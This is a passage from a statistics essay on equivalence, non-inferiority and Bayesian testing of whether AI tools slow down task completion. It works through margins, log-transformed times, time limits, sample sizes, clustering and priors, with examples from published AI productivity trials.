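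When agents could use only a limited amount of text, those that planned first succeeded about 10 percentage points less often than those that started immediately. TOST gave p-values of .50 and .47, depending on how the researchers counted one missing result, so the test clearly did not show equivalence. A pass would have been hard to interpret, because nothing in the record explains why a loss of 10 points would be acceptable. The agents that started immediately succeeded 55% of the time, so such a loss would be almost a fifth of their successful repairs. Zhang and colleagues at least say that the rationale is missing, which lets readers apply their own margin.

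### The smallest margin that would have passed

*What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (Campbell and Gustafson, 2018) discusses what researchers can do when the margin is disputed or is chosen after the data are collected. One option is to report the smallest margin with which the trial would have passed. For equivalence, this is the distance from zero to the further end of the 90% interval. For non-inferiority, it is the upper end, if that is above zero. The table gives approximate values for trials from earlier sections.

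| Trial | Smallest margin for equivalence | Smallest margin for non-inferiority | Non-inferiority margin as a share of control time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office task, 20 per group | 5.9 min | 5.9 min | 20% |
| Office task, 200 per group | 2.25 min | 2.25 min | 7.5% |
| GPT-4 for diagnosis | 177 s | 13 s | 2% |
| GPT-4 for management decisions | 205 s | 205 s | 30% |
| German colonoscopy trial | 28 s | 28 s | 7% |

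These numbers summarize what each trial ruled out. A hospital that could accept 20 extra seconds per case can see that the diagnostic trial is good enough for its purposes but the management trial is not.

Every trial has some smallest passing margin, however slow the tool or small the sample, so reporting that margin is not a test. If researchers adopt it as their margin, they will announce equivalence every time, and the announcement will carry no information. The statistician Tie-Hua Ng made a related point in 2003, that a repeat of the same experiment, tested against the margin taken from the first run, would pass only about half the time. In the large office trial, where that margin is 2.25 minutes, a repeat would pass only if its measured slowdown were below the first result of 0.6 minutes, and it is as likely to be above that result as below it.

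Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, think researchers should report this number instead of testing a fixed margin. They accept that it does not limit the rate of false claims of equivalence in the usual sense, but argue that limiting that rate is the wrong standard. The true effect will be smaller than the reported number in at least 95% of trials, so anyone facing a decision can use it to limit their likely loss, whatever delay they consider acceptable.

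Their argument is a good reason to report the bound in every trial, but it does not justify the word "equivalent". "The slowdown is probably below 2.25 minutes" is a claim about the tool's effect on time. "The tool makes no meaningful difference" adds that 2.25 minutes is too little to matter, which the data cannot show. Researchers who want to claim that still need a reason for their margin.

The 95% guarantee also holds only if researchers fix the error rate in advance. It fails if they look at the bounds for several error rates and then report the most attractive. Koobs and Koning construct a whole curve of bounds that remains valid after such a search. They use e-values, a measure of evidence that averages no more than 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. The bound at any particular error rate is generally wider than it would be if that rate had been fixed in advance.

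### Drift from one tool to the next

Even a well-chosen margin can allow too large a slowdown when researchers use it repeatedly. Suppose a company accepts an AI tool after showing that it is non-inferior to working without AI, with a margin of 3 minutes. The company then compares each new tool with the previous one, using the same margin. If each tool adds 1 minute to a 30-minute task, the fourth makes the task 4 minutes longer than it was without AI. The total slowdown exceeds the margin, although each comparison involved a slowdown of only 1 minute.

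Larger trials do not prevent this. With 200 people per group, a tool that adds 1 minute has about a 64% chance of passing each time. With 1,000 per group, it will almost always pass, which is the correct result because it is less than 3 minutes slower than the tool before it.

Medical researchers use the term "biocreep" for a cycle in which a slightly worse treatment becomes the standard for the next trial, as Beryl and Vach (2011) describe in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* A worse treatment is more likely to be accepted when participants do not stick to their assigned treatment, because the groups then look more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior treatment can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%.

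*A victim of its own progress* (2026), which discusses migraine drugs, recommends basing margins partly on the original placebo trials, not only on the latest comparison between two drugs. For AI tools, the equivalent is a comparison with people working unaided. A company could include a group without AI in every trial and apply the 3-minute margin to that comparison. This is often easier than giving patients a placebo, but it becomes harder once people are used to the tool.

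If including a group without AI is impractical, the company can treat the 3 minutes as the total slowdown allowed compared with no AI. If the first trial could not rule out a slowdown of up to 2.25 minutes, the company should use the remaining 0.75 minutes as the margin when comparing the next tool with the first. This assumes that the first tool still slows people down by no more than it did in the original trial, which becomes less certain as the staff and their tasks change.

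The allowance also requires an earlier comparison of the first tool with unaided work. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* (2025) cautions that showing that two new treatments are equivalent usually teaches researchers little if neither has good evidence behind it. Likewise, a task could take the same time, to within seconds, with either of two AI assistants and still take longer than it would without one.

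## Testing completion times: logarithms, repeated tasks, time limits and sample size

Completion times are rarely spread evenly around their average, although the calculations so far have treated them as if they were. Nobody can finish a task in less than zero minutes, but there is no upper limit when something goes wrong, so the data are often skewed, with a few people taking several times as long as everyone else.

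The causes of long completion times also tend to multiply the time rather than add a fixed amount to it. Someone who reads half as fast as a colleague takes twice as long over both a short email and a long report, which could mean an extra minute for the email and an extra hour for the report. Logarithms suit such data because they turn equal ratios into equal differences. Going from 15 minutes to 30 adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm of the time, and so does going from 30 to 60. On this scale, the distribution of completion times is usually roughly symmetric, as the t tests behind TOST assume.

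Averaging the logarithms of completion times and converting the result back into minutes gives the geometric mean. For two tasks of 20 and 45 minutes, the geometric mean is 30 minutes, while the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 32.5 minutes because long times raise it more. Converting the difference between two groups' average logarithms back in the same way gives the ratio of their geometric means.

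A test on the logarithms of completion times compares the times as a ratio, so its margin must also be a ratio. A 10% slowdown is a ratio of 1.10, or ln 1.10 = 0.095 on the log scale. The matching limit for speedups is −0.095, a ratio of 0.91. The rest of TOST stays the same.

Suppose a trial has 200 people per group, the geometric mean is 2% longer with AI, and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.6 in each group. The difference in average logarithms is ln 1.02 = 0.020, and the standard error is 0.6 × √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.06:

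- against the speedup, t = (0.020 + 0.095) / 0.06 = 1.92, and p is about 0.03
- against the slowdown, t = (0.020 − 0.095) / 0.06 = −1.26, and p is about 0.10

The trial does not show equivalence within 10%, because its 90% interval, converted back to a ratio, runs from 0.92 to 1.13. The large office trial had as many people and the same time ratio, but it passed with a 3-minute margin, also 10%, because its times varied less. A standard deviation of 10 minutes on a 30-minute task is about 0.32 on the log scale. With a log-scale standard deviation of 0.6, about two-thirds of people would take between 16 and 55 minutes.

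The larger figure is realistic for some kinds of work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's 2025 experiment with software developers, found standard deviations of 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without, after adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take.

### A limit in minutes on a logarithmic scale

The same number can be a strict margin in minutes and a very lenient one on the log scale, and Zielinski, Tadeja and colleagues (2025) seem to have confused the two in *Using Mobile AR for Rapid Feasibility Analysis for Deployment of Robots*. They asked 22 people with little experience of installing robots to check, with an augmented-reality phone app, whether a robot arm could do a job in a given workspace. Each person did a simple task and a complex one. The researchers ran TOST on completion times, though they did not compare work with and without AI.

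The simple task took 6.88 minutes on average and the complex one 7.66. The researchers took natural logarithms of the times and found no significant difference (t = 1.376, p = .183). They then ran TOST with limits of −0.5 and +0.5, which they labelled as minutes. They reported p = .0002 and concluded that task complexity had no significant effect on time within those limits.

That p-value is impossible if the test was in minutes, because the observed difference of 0.78 minutes is above the upper limit. The test against that limit then always gives a p-value above 0.5, however many people take part.

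The likely explanation is that the researchers applied the limits of ±0.5 to the logarithms. They do not say so, but we can check whether their numbers fit. Let d be the difference in average logarithms and SE its standard error:

- the ordinary test gives d / SE = 1.376
- with 22 people, p = .0002 requires a t statistic of about −4.2, so (d − 0.5) / SE = −4.2

Both equations hold if SE is about 0.09 and d is about 0.12, which means that the complex task took about 13% longer. The printed averages and standard deviations also imply a difference of about 0.12, if the times have the skewed shape that logarithms make symmetrical. This agreement makes a confusion of units more likely than a misprint, although only the original data or code could confirm it.

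A difference of 0.5 on the log scale is a ratio of 1.65. If this explanation is right, Zielinski and colleagues ruled out only a slowdown of 65% or more, which would add four and a half minutes to the simple task. The 90% interval for the ratio would run from about 0.97 to 1.32, so the complex task could take up to 2.2 minutes longer. The data would not come close to ruling out a slowdown of half a minute, about 7% of the simple task's time. The researchers were more careful with a questionnaire about how absorbed people felt, where TOST failed to show equivalence and they called the result inconclusive.

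Readers can catch this kind of mistake without calculation by comparing the observed difference with the margin in the same units. If the difference is larger than the margin, the study cannot show equivalence.

### Equal typical times, unequal hours

Even a correct test on logarithms can miss a large increase in average time, because it compares geometric means, which give little weight to very long times. Suppose 100 tasks take 30 minutes each without AI. With AI, 90 of them take 24 minutes each, but in the other 10 the tool misleads people and they take 224 minutes each. The geometric mean stays at about 30 minutes, while the arithmetic mean rises from 30 to 44.

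| | Without AI | With AI | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 30 min | 24 min | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 30 min | 30 min | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean | 30 min | 44 min | 1.47 |
| Total for 100 tasks | 50 hours | 73 hours | 1.47 |

A large trial with these results would show equivalence on the log scale, even though the work takes 23 more hours with AI and an employer pays for those hours. Total hours equal the arithmetic mean multiplied by the number of tasks, and substituting the median or geometric mean does not generally give the right total.

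Health economists have the same problem with the cost of treating patients, since a few patients with complications cost far more than the rest. Thompson and Barber (2000), in *How should cost data in pragmatic randomised trials be analysed?*, argue that a hospital can work out the budget it needs only from the arithmetic mean. In a trial they cite of two operations for heavy menstrual bleeding, the less invasive operation had a median cost of £523, a geometric mean of £683 and an arithmetic mean of £790. For hysterectomy, the figures were £1,053, £1,100 and £1,110. The less invasive operation looks 50% cheaper by the median and 38% by the geometric mean, but using it instead of hysterectomy would cut the hospital's spending by 29%.

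Thompson and Barber also warn that a non-significant difference in geometric means does not imply one in arithmetic means. The same is true of equivalence. The two ratios agree if times vary equally in both groups on the log scale. If they do not, and the logarithms follow a normal distribution, then

ratio of arithmetic means = ratio of geometric means × e^((s₁² − s₀²) / 2)

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the logarithms with and without AI. If AI left the geometric mean unchanged but raised the standard deviation from 0.60 to 0.75, total hours would rise by almost 11%, more than the whole of a 10% margin.

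METR's data show a smaller gap of this kind. According to *Counting the Bandages*, tasks took 18.8% longer with AI by the geometric mean and 24.0% longer by the arithmetic mean. Most of the gap comes from the greater spread of times with AI, which alone would raise 18.8% to about 23%. In METR's follow-up experiment in late 2025, the arithmetic mean was more favorable to AI. Developers who had also taken part in the original experiment were 18% faster with AI by the geometric mean and 25% faster by the arithmetic mean.

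Neither average shows how often AI helped. Nobody in the original experiment did the same task both with and without AI, and *Counting the Bandages* calculates that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 2.6% to 82.1% of the tasks.

Researchers can test the arithmetic mean directly. Thompson and Barber found that ordinary t tests on untransformed costs usually work well enough, and they recommend checking the result with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data. A regression can also compare arithmetic means and express the result as a ratio. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) used one to compare an AI chatbot with a graphical dashboard for industrial decisions. The average time was 214 seconds with the chatbot and 222 with the dashboard, a ratio of 0.964 (95% interval 0.857 to 1.083, p = .534). With a 10% margin set in advance, the study would have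 shown that the chatbot was non-inferior on time, but not that the two were equivalent, because the 90% interval extends down to about 0.87, below the limit of 0.91.

A few very long tasks can change the arithmetic mean a great deal, which usually makes the estimate less precise. In the re-analysis of METR's data, the interval was about a fifth wider for arithmetic means than for geometric means when both are on the log scale. The median, which some researchers report when times are skewed, does not reflect how long the longest tasks take, and it is not the best measure of a typical time either. In simulations based on 61 usability tasks, Sauro and Lewis found that the geometric mean estimated the centre of the population with 13% less error than the sample median.

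Researchers should choose between geometric and arithmetic means based on the claim they want to make. A test on geometric means is enough for "a typical task takes about as long with AI", but a claim about staffing or cost needs arithmetic means. Researchers should say before the trial which claim they will test, because the data may support only one.

### Time limits

Many trials stop people after a fixed time, which cuts short the long attempts that raise the total most. If the researchers in the example with 100 tasks had stopped everyone after 60 minutes, the 10 failures would count as 60 minutes each instead of 224. The recorded total with AI would be 46 hours, so AI would seem to save 8% of the time when it actually adds 47%.

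If the researchers left out the unfinished tasks, as many do, AI would seem to cut completion time by 20%. The remaining tasks are the ones that went well, so a tool that fails completely on a task looks better than one that only slows people down.

A time limit can also make AI look worse than it is if more people run out of time without AI. Zielinski and colleagues had five experts try the simple task in conventional simulation software with a 30-minute limit. Only two finished, and both left out a step. The study reports an average of 25.81 minutes for this method. The real average was longer, whether that figure covers only the two who finished or counts the other three as 30 minutes, so the comparison understates the time the app saved.

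The simplest precaution is a time limit that almost everyone can meet. When that is impractical, researchers should report how many people in each group ran out of time. They can also use survival analysis, which medical statisticians developed for patients still alive when a study ends. With a 60-minute limit, it treats an unfinished attempt as taking more than 60 minutes, rather than as taking exactly 60 or as missing. Some survival models estimate the ratio of the groups' completion times, which researchers can compare with the equivalence margin in the usual way.

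But survival analysis cannot show how long the unfinished tasks would have taken. In the example, the data would be the same whether they would have taken 70 minutes or 7 hours, so an estimate of total hours would depend on an assumption about the time after 60 minutes. Researchers can avoid that assumption by limiting the claim to the average time spent within the first hour. That average may be the right measure for an employer who would take the task away from anyone still working on it after an hour, although someone else would then have to finish the work.

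### How many people a trial needs

If the true difference is zero, Lakens gives the approximate number of people a trial needs in each group to show equivalence:

n = 2 × s² × (z_α + z_β/2)² / margin²

Here s is the standard deviation and α is the error rate of each test. β is the risk of failing to show equivalence when the tool makes no difference, so it is 20% for a trial with 80% power. Each z is the number of standard errors that cuts off the corresponding share of a normal distribution. The formula uses half of β because the trial can fail to rule out the slowdown or fail to rule out the speedup.

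For log times with a standard deviation of 0.6, 5% tests and 80% power, a 10% margin requires

n = 2 × 0.6² × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.0953² ≈ 680 people per group

A 25% margin requires only about 125 people per group, because ln 1.25 is 0.223 and the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin's logarithm. An equivalence test does not need many more people than an ordinary trial designed to detect a difference of the same size. An ordinary trial with an 80% chance of detecting a true 10% slowdown would need about 620 people per group.

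A non-inferiority trial can fail on only one side, so researchers replace z_β/2 with z_β, which is 0.842. With a 10% margin, they need about 490 people per group. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* also uses z_β in its formula for equivalence. A team that followed it would recruit 490 people per group and have only about a 60% chance of showing equivalence.

A trial of log times, like the small office trial, can be too small to pass even if the observed difference is exactly zero. With a standard deviation of 0.6 and a 10% margin, this happens when there are fewer than about 215 people per group.

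All these numbers rest on the assumption that AI makes no difference. *Through the looking glass* explains that this assumption is usual for non-inferiority trials, and that the required sample shrinks considerably if the new treatment is slightly better. If AI saves 3% of the time, about 280 people per group are enough to show non-inferiority within 10%. If it adds 3%, the trial needs about 1,030 per group, although a 3% slowdown is well within the margin.

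### Pairing

In a paired design, each person works both with and without AI, and the researchers analyse the difference between that person's two log times. Someone who is slow at everything is slow in both conditions, so most of that slowness cancels out. The precision depends on r, the correlation between people's times in the two conditions. For log times with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each condition, the differences have a standard deviation of

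√(0.6² + 0.6² − 2 × r × 0.6 × 0.6)

which is 0.6 when r is 0.5 and about 0.46 when r is 0.7. The number of people needed is (1 − r) times the number per group in an unpaired trial, and there is only one group to recruit. The table gives the total number of people, rounded to the nearest five, for 80% power if AI makes no difference.

| Design | Equivalence, 10% margin | Equivalence, 25% margin | Non-inferiority, 10% margin |
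|---|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 1,360 | 250 | 980 |
| Paired, r = 0.5 | 340 | 65 | 245 |
| Paired, r = 0.7 | 205 | 40 | 150 |

Pairing helps even if a person's two times are unrelated, because each person then supplies two times instead of one.

People remember a task they have already done, which complicates testing them on it twice. The radiologists who looked for aneurysms read the same scans twice, about 40 days apart. More often, researchers use different tasks and randomise which ones people do with AI and in what order. Differences between the tasks then add noise and lower the correlation. People may also use what they learned from the AI on tasks they do without it, which would make the tool's effect look smaller.

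In *CHORUS* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 30 professional translators revised machine translations with a new multi-agent system and with an ordinary chatbot. The geometric mean time with the new system was 0.662 times that with the chatbot (95% interval 0.567 to 0.772). The reported t statistic implies that the paired differences in log time had a standard deviation of about 0.6, similar to the middle row of the table.

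That analysis treated 60 differences, two from each of 30 translators, as independent. If each translator's two differences had been identical, the study would effectively have had only 30 observations, and the interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.83. The saving is large enough to remain clear even with this wider interval, but a claim of equivalence often would not hold after the same correction because it requires a narrow interval.

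### Several tasks from each person

METR's 2025 experiment had about 250 tasks, but only 16 developers did them. Completion times from the same person are not independent, because they all depend on that person's speed, habits and skill with AI. The tenth task from one developer therefore adds less information about developers in general than the first task from a new developer.

How much this matters depends on what the researchers randomise. If they assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI, they have to multiply the number of tasks they would need if tasks were independent by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of tasks per person and ρ is the correlation between two tasks by the same person. With 250 tasks from 16 people and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is about 8.3, so the tasks carry about as much information as 30 independent ones.

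If the researchers randomise each task instead, everyone works under both conditions and differences in general speed cancel out, as they do with pairing. To show equivalence within 10% with a ρ of 0.5 and ten tasks per person, a trial that randomises people needs about 750 of them. One that gives each person five tasks with AI and five without needs about 70, if AI affects everyone equally. METR (2026) considered assigning each developer to either AI or no AI in future experiments, and listed lower power as one of the drawbacks.

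AI probably affects people differently, and randomising tasks does not remove that variation. Suppose its effect on log time has a standard deviation of 0.2 from person to person. A tool that makes no difference on average would then slow some people by 20% and speed up others by as much, and the trial with ten tasks per person would need about 105 people instead of 70. With 16 people, it would rarely show equivalence within 10% even if each of them did thousands of tasks, because the researchers would know the effect on those 16 people precisely but still know little about the effect on anyone else.

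This is a reason to calculate intervals that allow for clustering by person. The choice of method matters most when there are few people. For METR's 18.8% slowdown, *Counting the Bandages* reproduces METR's clustered interval of +1.6% to +39.0%, but also gives another of −0.2% to +41.6% from the same data and estimate. Only the first excludes zero. Both extend far beyond a 10% margin, which is unsurprising because 250 tasks would be too few for a 10% equivalence test even if they were all independent.

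For a fixed total number of tasks, it is usually better to recruit more people than to give each person more tasks. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, tested this by drawing simulated experiments from eight large sets of reaction-time data. For most of the 19 effects, power was higher with many people doing a few trials each. The best combination depended on how the effect changed with practice, which may matter more for AI tools than for reaction-time tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the new system's advantage grew as the translators worked through their sentences, so a trial with one or two sentences per person would have measured only how beginners use it.

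The tasks in a trial are a sample, just as the participants are. If everyone does the same three tasks, recruiting more people makes the result for those tasks more precise, but does not show whether AI would slow people down on other tasks. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people who each respond to 40 words. A response in those experiments takes about a second, but at 30 minutes per task, 1,600 observations in each of two conditions would take 1,600 hours of work.

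## Bayesian tests of no slowdown

A manager deciding whether to buy an AI tool may want to know how likely it is to slow people down by 3 minutes or more. A Bayesian analysis gives that probability, provided researchers state how plausible they considered each possible difference before the trial. TOST does not give it, but limits how often researchers wrongly declare equivalence over many trials.

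They state this as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the true difference. Bayes' rule combines it with the data to give an updated distribution, the posterior:

posterior probability ∝ prior probability × likelihood

The likelihood of a value is how probable the observed data would be if that value were the true difference. Updating on the data shifts probability from values that fit it badly to values that fit it well.

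### The office trial with three priors

The simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats every possible difference as equally plausible. With this prior, the posterior for the office trial with 200 people per group is a normal distribution centred on the observed difference of +0.6 minutes. Its standard deviation is the standard error, 1.0 minutes. A 3-minute slowdown is 2.4 standard deviations above the centre, and 99.2% of a normal distribution lies below that point. The probability that any slowdown from AI is less than 3 minutes is therefore about 99%.

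The one-sided test against a 3-minute slowdown gave a p-value of 0.008, the same as the posterior probability of a slowdown of 3 minutes or more (1 − 0.992). The numbers match because both depend on how many standard errors separate 0.6 from 3. However, the p-value is the probability of a result this low or lower if AI adds 3 minutes, while the posterior probability is the probability that AI adds 3 minutes or more, given the result. A flat prior also justifies saying that the 95% confidence interval has a 95% probability of containing the true difference, which is otherwise a mistake.

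Taken literally, a flat prior is strange, because it makes a 10-hour slowdown on a 30-minute task as plausible as a 10-second one. Someone who knows that AI slowed METR's developers by about 20% might instead use a normal prior centred on +6 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3. An enthusiast might centre the same prior on −6 minutes. With a normal prior, the centre of the posterior is an average of the prior's centre and the observed difference, each weighted by 1 / (standard deviation)², using the standard error for the observed difference. For the pessimist and the trial with 20 people per group, the weights are 1/3² = 0.111 and 1/3.16² = 0.100, so the centre is

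(0.111 × 6 + 0.100 × 0.6) / 0.211 ≈ 3.4 minutes

The table shows the probability that AI slows people down by less than 3 minutes.

| Prior | Before the trial | After 20 per group | After 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | not defined | 77% | 99% |
| Pessimistic (centred on +6 min) | 16% | 42% | 98% |
| Optimistic (centred on −6 min) | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.9% |

With 200 people per group, the pessimist and the optimist nearly agree, and both are close to the one-sided test, but with 20 per group they disagree widely. In the smaller trial, the optimist could report a 99.7% probability that AI causes no meaningful slowdown, even though the trial falls far short of passing the non-inferiority test. The optimist's probability was slightly higher before the trial, so this confidence comes from the prior.

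### The region of practical equivalence

In Bayesian analysis, the region of practical equivalence (ROPE) is the range of differences too small to matter. Here it lies between the two equivalence bounds, −3 and +3 minutes. With a flat prior, 99% of the large trial's posterior lies inside the ROPE, compared with 64% of the small trial's.

The psychologist John Kruschke introduced a widely used decision rule, which *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation* explains. The rule compares the region with the 95% highest density interval, the range that contains 95% of the posterior and in which every value has a higher probability density than any value outside. Researchers accept "no difference" for practical purposes if the whole interval is inside the region, reject it if the whole interval is outside, and otherwise withhold judgement.

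With a flat prior, this rule is stricter than TOST at the 5% level, which requires only the 90% interval to fit inside the region. If the observed slowdown in the large trial had been 1.2 minutes, the result would have passed TOST but been "undecided" under this rule, even though 96% of the posterior would have been inside the region.

A more serious flaw is that the rule's conclusion can change when the same quantity is expressed on a different scale. *The HDI+ROPE decision rule is logically incoherent but we can fix it* (Etz, Chávez De la Peña and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a hamster trained to sniff out unsafe cheese. The hamster is right 32 times out of 47, and its owners count any success rate from 47% to 53% as guessing. If they express its success rate as a probability, the interval lies outside the region, and they conclude that the hamster is not guessing. If they express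 the same rate as odds, the interval overlaps the region, and they must withhold judgement. This happens because converting a probability to odds stretches some parts of the scale more than others, so different values end up with the highest density.

Completion times have the same problem, because researchers can analyse them as ratios or as logarithms of ratios. The choice of scale can change the verdict between "equivalent" and "undecided", but not from "equivalent" to "different".

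Etz and colleagues recommend reporting the share of the posterior inside the region, which is the same on every scale. For the hamster, it is about 2%. The share can also be more informative than the verdict. In a trial of a programme to reduce cannabis use among Australian students, the interval for the odds ratio after 24 months was 0.27 to 1.01. This overlapped a region of 0.9 to 1.1, so the researchers called the result ambiguous. But Etz and colleagues calculate that 91% of the posterior was below the region and only 6% was inside it, so the programme had probably made a meaningful difference.

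When readers may disagree about the margin, researchers can report the posterior probability for several margins, as *Bayesian Approaches to Testing a Point (“Null”) Hypothesis* suggests. In the large office trial, with a flat prior, the probability is 99% that the slowdown is below 3 minutes, 92% that it is below 2 minutes, and 66% that it is below 1 minute. The probability that AI does not slow people down at all is 27%.

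### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses by asking how many times more probable the data are under one than under the other. The usual null hypothesis is that the difference is exactly zero. The alternative has to be a distribution, because "AI makes some difference" does not specify how probable any particular result would be. Researchers might suppose, for example, that if AI does affect time, its effect comes from a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of τ minutes. For an observed difference d with standard error SE, the Bayes factor in favour of no difference is then

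√(1 + τ²/SE²) × e^(−(d²/2) × (1/SE² − 1/(SE² + τ²)))

The result depends heavily on τ. The table uses the office trial with 200 people per group, first with its actual result and then with an observed slowdown of 2.5 minutes, which is statistically significant (p = 0.01).

| τ | Observed +0.6 min | Observed +2.5 min |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 1.3 to 1 for no difference | 3.4 to 1 for a difference |
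| 3 min | 2.7 to 1 for no difference | 5.3 to 1 for a difference |
| 10 min | 8.4 to 1 for no difference | 2.2 to 1 for a difference |
| 30 min | 25 to 1 for no difference | 1.3 to 1 for no difference |

With τ at 30 minutes, effects as long as the whole task are quite likely under the alternative. The alternative spreads its probability over so many large effects that it assigns little to results near the one observed, so the test favors "no difference". Statisticians call the extreme case Lindley's paradox, in which a vague enough alternative makes even a clearly significant slowdown count as evidence of no slowdown.

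A vague alternative can also make a small trial look convincing. With 20 people per group and τ at 30 minutes, the Bayes factor is about 9 to 1 for no difference, although the trial's 95% confidence interval includes a 7-minute slowdown. The Bayes factor shows that zero fits the data better than effects of half an hour or more, but it does not rule out a slowdown of 3 minutes. Researchers should base τ on the effects of similar tools and show how the result changes with other values.

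Researchers can instead compute a Bayes factor for the region by dividing the posterior odds that the difference is inside it by the prior odds. *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE) Procedure* (2019) uses this kind of relationship to calculate Bayes factors from the output of standard Bayesian software. This Bayes factor takes the margin into account but still depends on the prior. For the large office trial and a margin of 3 minutes, the Bayes factor is about 95 with a prior standard deviation of 3 minutes and about 1,400 with one of 30 minutes. The posterior probability that the difference is inside the region hardly changes, from 99.5% to 99.2%. The Bayes factor is larger with the wider prior because the region's prior probability is then only 8%, so the data change the odds much more.

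### "Echoes of AI": the time cost for the next developer

An AI tool that saves one person time may make the next person's work take longer. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether other developers take longer to extend code written with AI. They analysed the times with both a significance test and a Bayesian model. They ran the experiment in late 2024, before coding agents that work largely on their own became common.

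In the first phase, developers added a search filter to a small recipe website written in Java. Those who already preferred working with AI used it, and the others did not. In the second phase, the researchers randomly assigned each new developer one of these solutions and asked them to add another filter without using AI. Seventy-five submitted working code, 40 building on AI-assisted solutions and 35 on unassisted ones. The time analysis includes 72.

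Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who inherited unassisted code. The difference of −37 minutes was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −90 to +38, p = .56). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was −0.079, which the paper describes as negligible.

With a neutral prior, centred on no effect, the Bayesian model estimated that the second developer took 12.6% less time on code by habitual AI users, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −46% to +33%. The probability of a speedup was 76%. With a pessimistic prior, this fell to about 38%, so a slowdown became more likely than a speedup. With an optimistic prior, the speedup passed the paper's 95% threshold for a "significant" effect.

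Borg and colleagues rightly treat this disagreement as a sign that they had too little data for a firm conclusion about time. They chose a Bayesian analysis partly because they consider it robust in small samples, but the prior matters most in small samples. Their priors were also strong. The model uses the logarithm of time, and the pessimistic prior is centred on +0.55, a 73% increase in time. The optimistic prior is centred on −0.55, which the researchers took from an earlier finding that GitHub Copilot made programmers 55% faster. But on a log scale, −0.55 is only a 42% reduction in time.

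None of these results rules out that AI-written code slows later developers down. The non-significant test had little power. The researchers calculated that it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least 0.66 standard deviations, and they interpret the result as evidence against large effects but not against smaller ones. The upper end of the confidence interval, +38 minutes, is 22% of the median time for unassisted code.

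The negligible effect size is also weak evidence against a slowdown. Cliff's delta measures how often someone in one group takes longer than someone in the other, minus how often they take less time. A value of −0.079 means that a randomly chosen developer with AI-assisted code was faster than one with unassisted code about 54% of the time. When times vary as much as they did here, where one developer took 13 hours, even a slowdown large enough to matter barely changes that percentage. For example, if log times had a standard deviation of 0.6, a 10% slowdown would give a delta of only about 0.09. The observed value is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.35 to +0.19 for groups of this size.

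The reported figures fit a roughly normal posterior on the log scale. With the neutral prior, that posterior gives about an 87% probability that inherited AI-assisted code does not slow developers down by 10% or more. The probability that the times are equivalent within a 10% margin is only about 25%, mostly because a large speedup is also plausible. Neither probability reaches 95%. The paper's statement that any speed improvement was "at most small" is also too strong, because the interval includes a 46% reduction in time.

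The design adds some uncertainty that the interval does not include. The first developers chose whether to use AI, and more of the AI users were beginners in Java. The model adjusts for skill, but the developers rated their own. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, and the researchers largely replaced those participants' recorded times with self-reported estimates. Two-thirds of the developers assigned to the second phase never submitted working code, so the times leave out anyone who gave up because the inherited code was too hard to follow.

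### Error rates or probabilities

The best argument for TOST and non-inferiority tests is that their error rates do not depend on anyone's beliefs. A tool that adds 3 minutes passes the non-inferiority test at most 5% of the time. Suppose the optimist accepts a tool whenever the posterior probability of a slowdown below 3 minutes is at least 95%. With 20 people per group, the optimist would accept a tool that adds 3 minutes about 78% of the time. A regulator, or a customer reading a vendor's trial, has good reason to want protection against that error.

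The best argument for the Bayesian approach is that a decision depends on the probability and consequences of each outcome. A manager can weigh a 1% chance of losing more than 3 minutes per task against the tool's benefits, whereas a test's 5% error rate doesn't give the probability that this particular tool causes such a loss. A prior also lets the analysis use earlier trials, which a stand-alone test ignores. If the prior accurately describes the range of tools people test, then about 95% of the tools given a 95% probability of staying below the margin will do so.

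In a simulation study, Linde and colleagues favoured Bayes factors partly because these detected equivalence more often than TOST and Kruschke's rule in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, repeated the simulations after adjusting the Bayesian methods to have the same maximum rate of false claims of equivalence, and the advantage of Bayes factors disappeared. Both Bayesian methods performed almost identically to the most powerful frequentist test, and TOST fell behind only when samples were small or margins narrow. The width of the prior no longer mattered, because the adjustment compensated for it.

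Keeping the error rate at 5% required a Bayes factor threshold of between 4 and 196, depending on the sample size, margin and prior. Linde and colleagues had used thresholds of 3 and 10. The lower one would have allowed more than 5% false claims in every case, which helps explain why Bayes factors had seemed more sensitive. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that researchers should choose between the approaches on principle rather than performance.

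For a trial as large as the office trial, with 200 people per group, researchers can easily report both the one-sided test and the posterior probability, using at least one sceptical prior. Both need a margin. The Bayesian analysis needs one because, with a flat prior, the probability that AI makes exactly no difference is zero, however large the trial.

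## Trials of AI assistance in programming and design

Researchers have timed programmers and designers in some careful trials of AI assistance, but a limited search found no AI trial in any field that set an equivalence or non-inferiority margin on time in advance. Readers can still compare the published results with their own margin, such as 10% (time ratios between 0.91 and 1.10).

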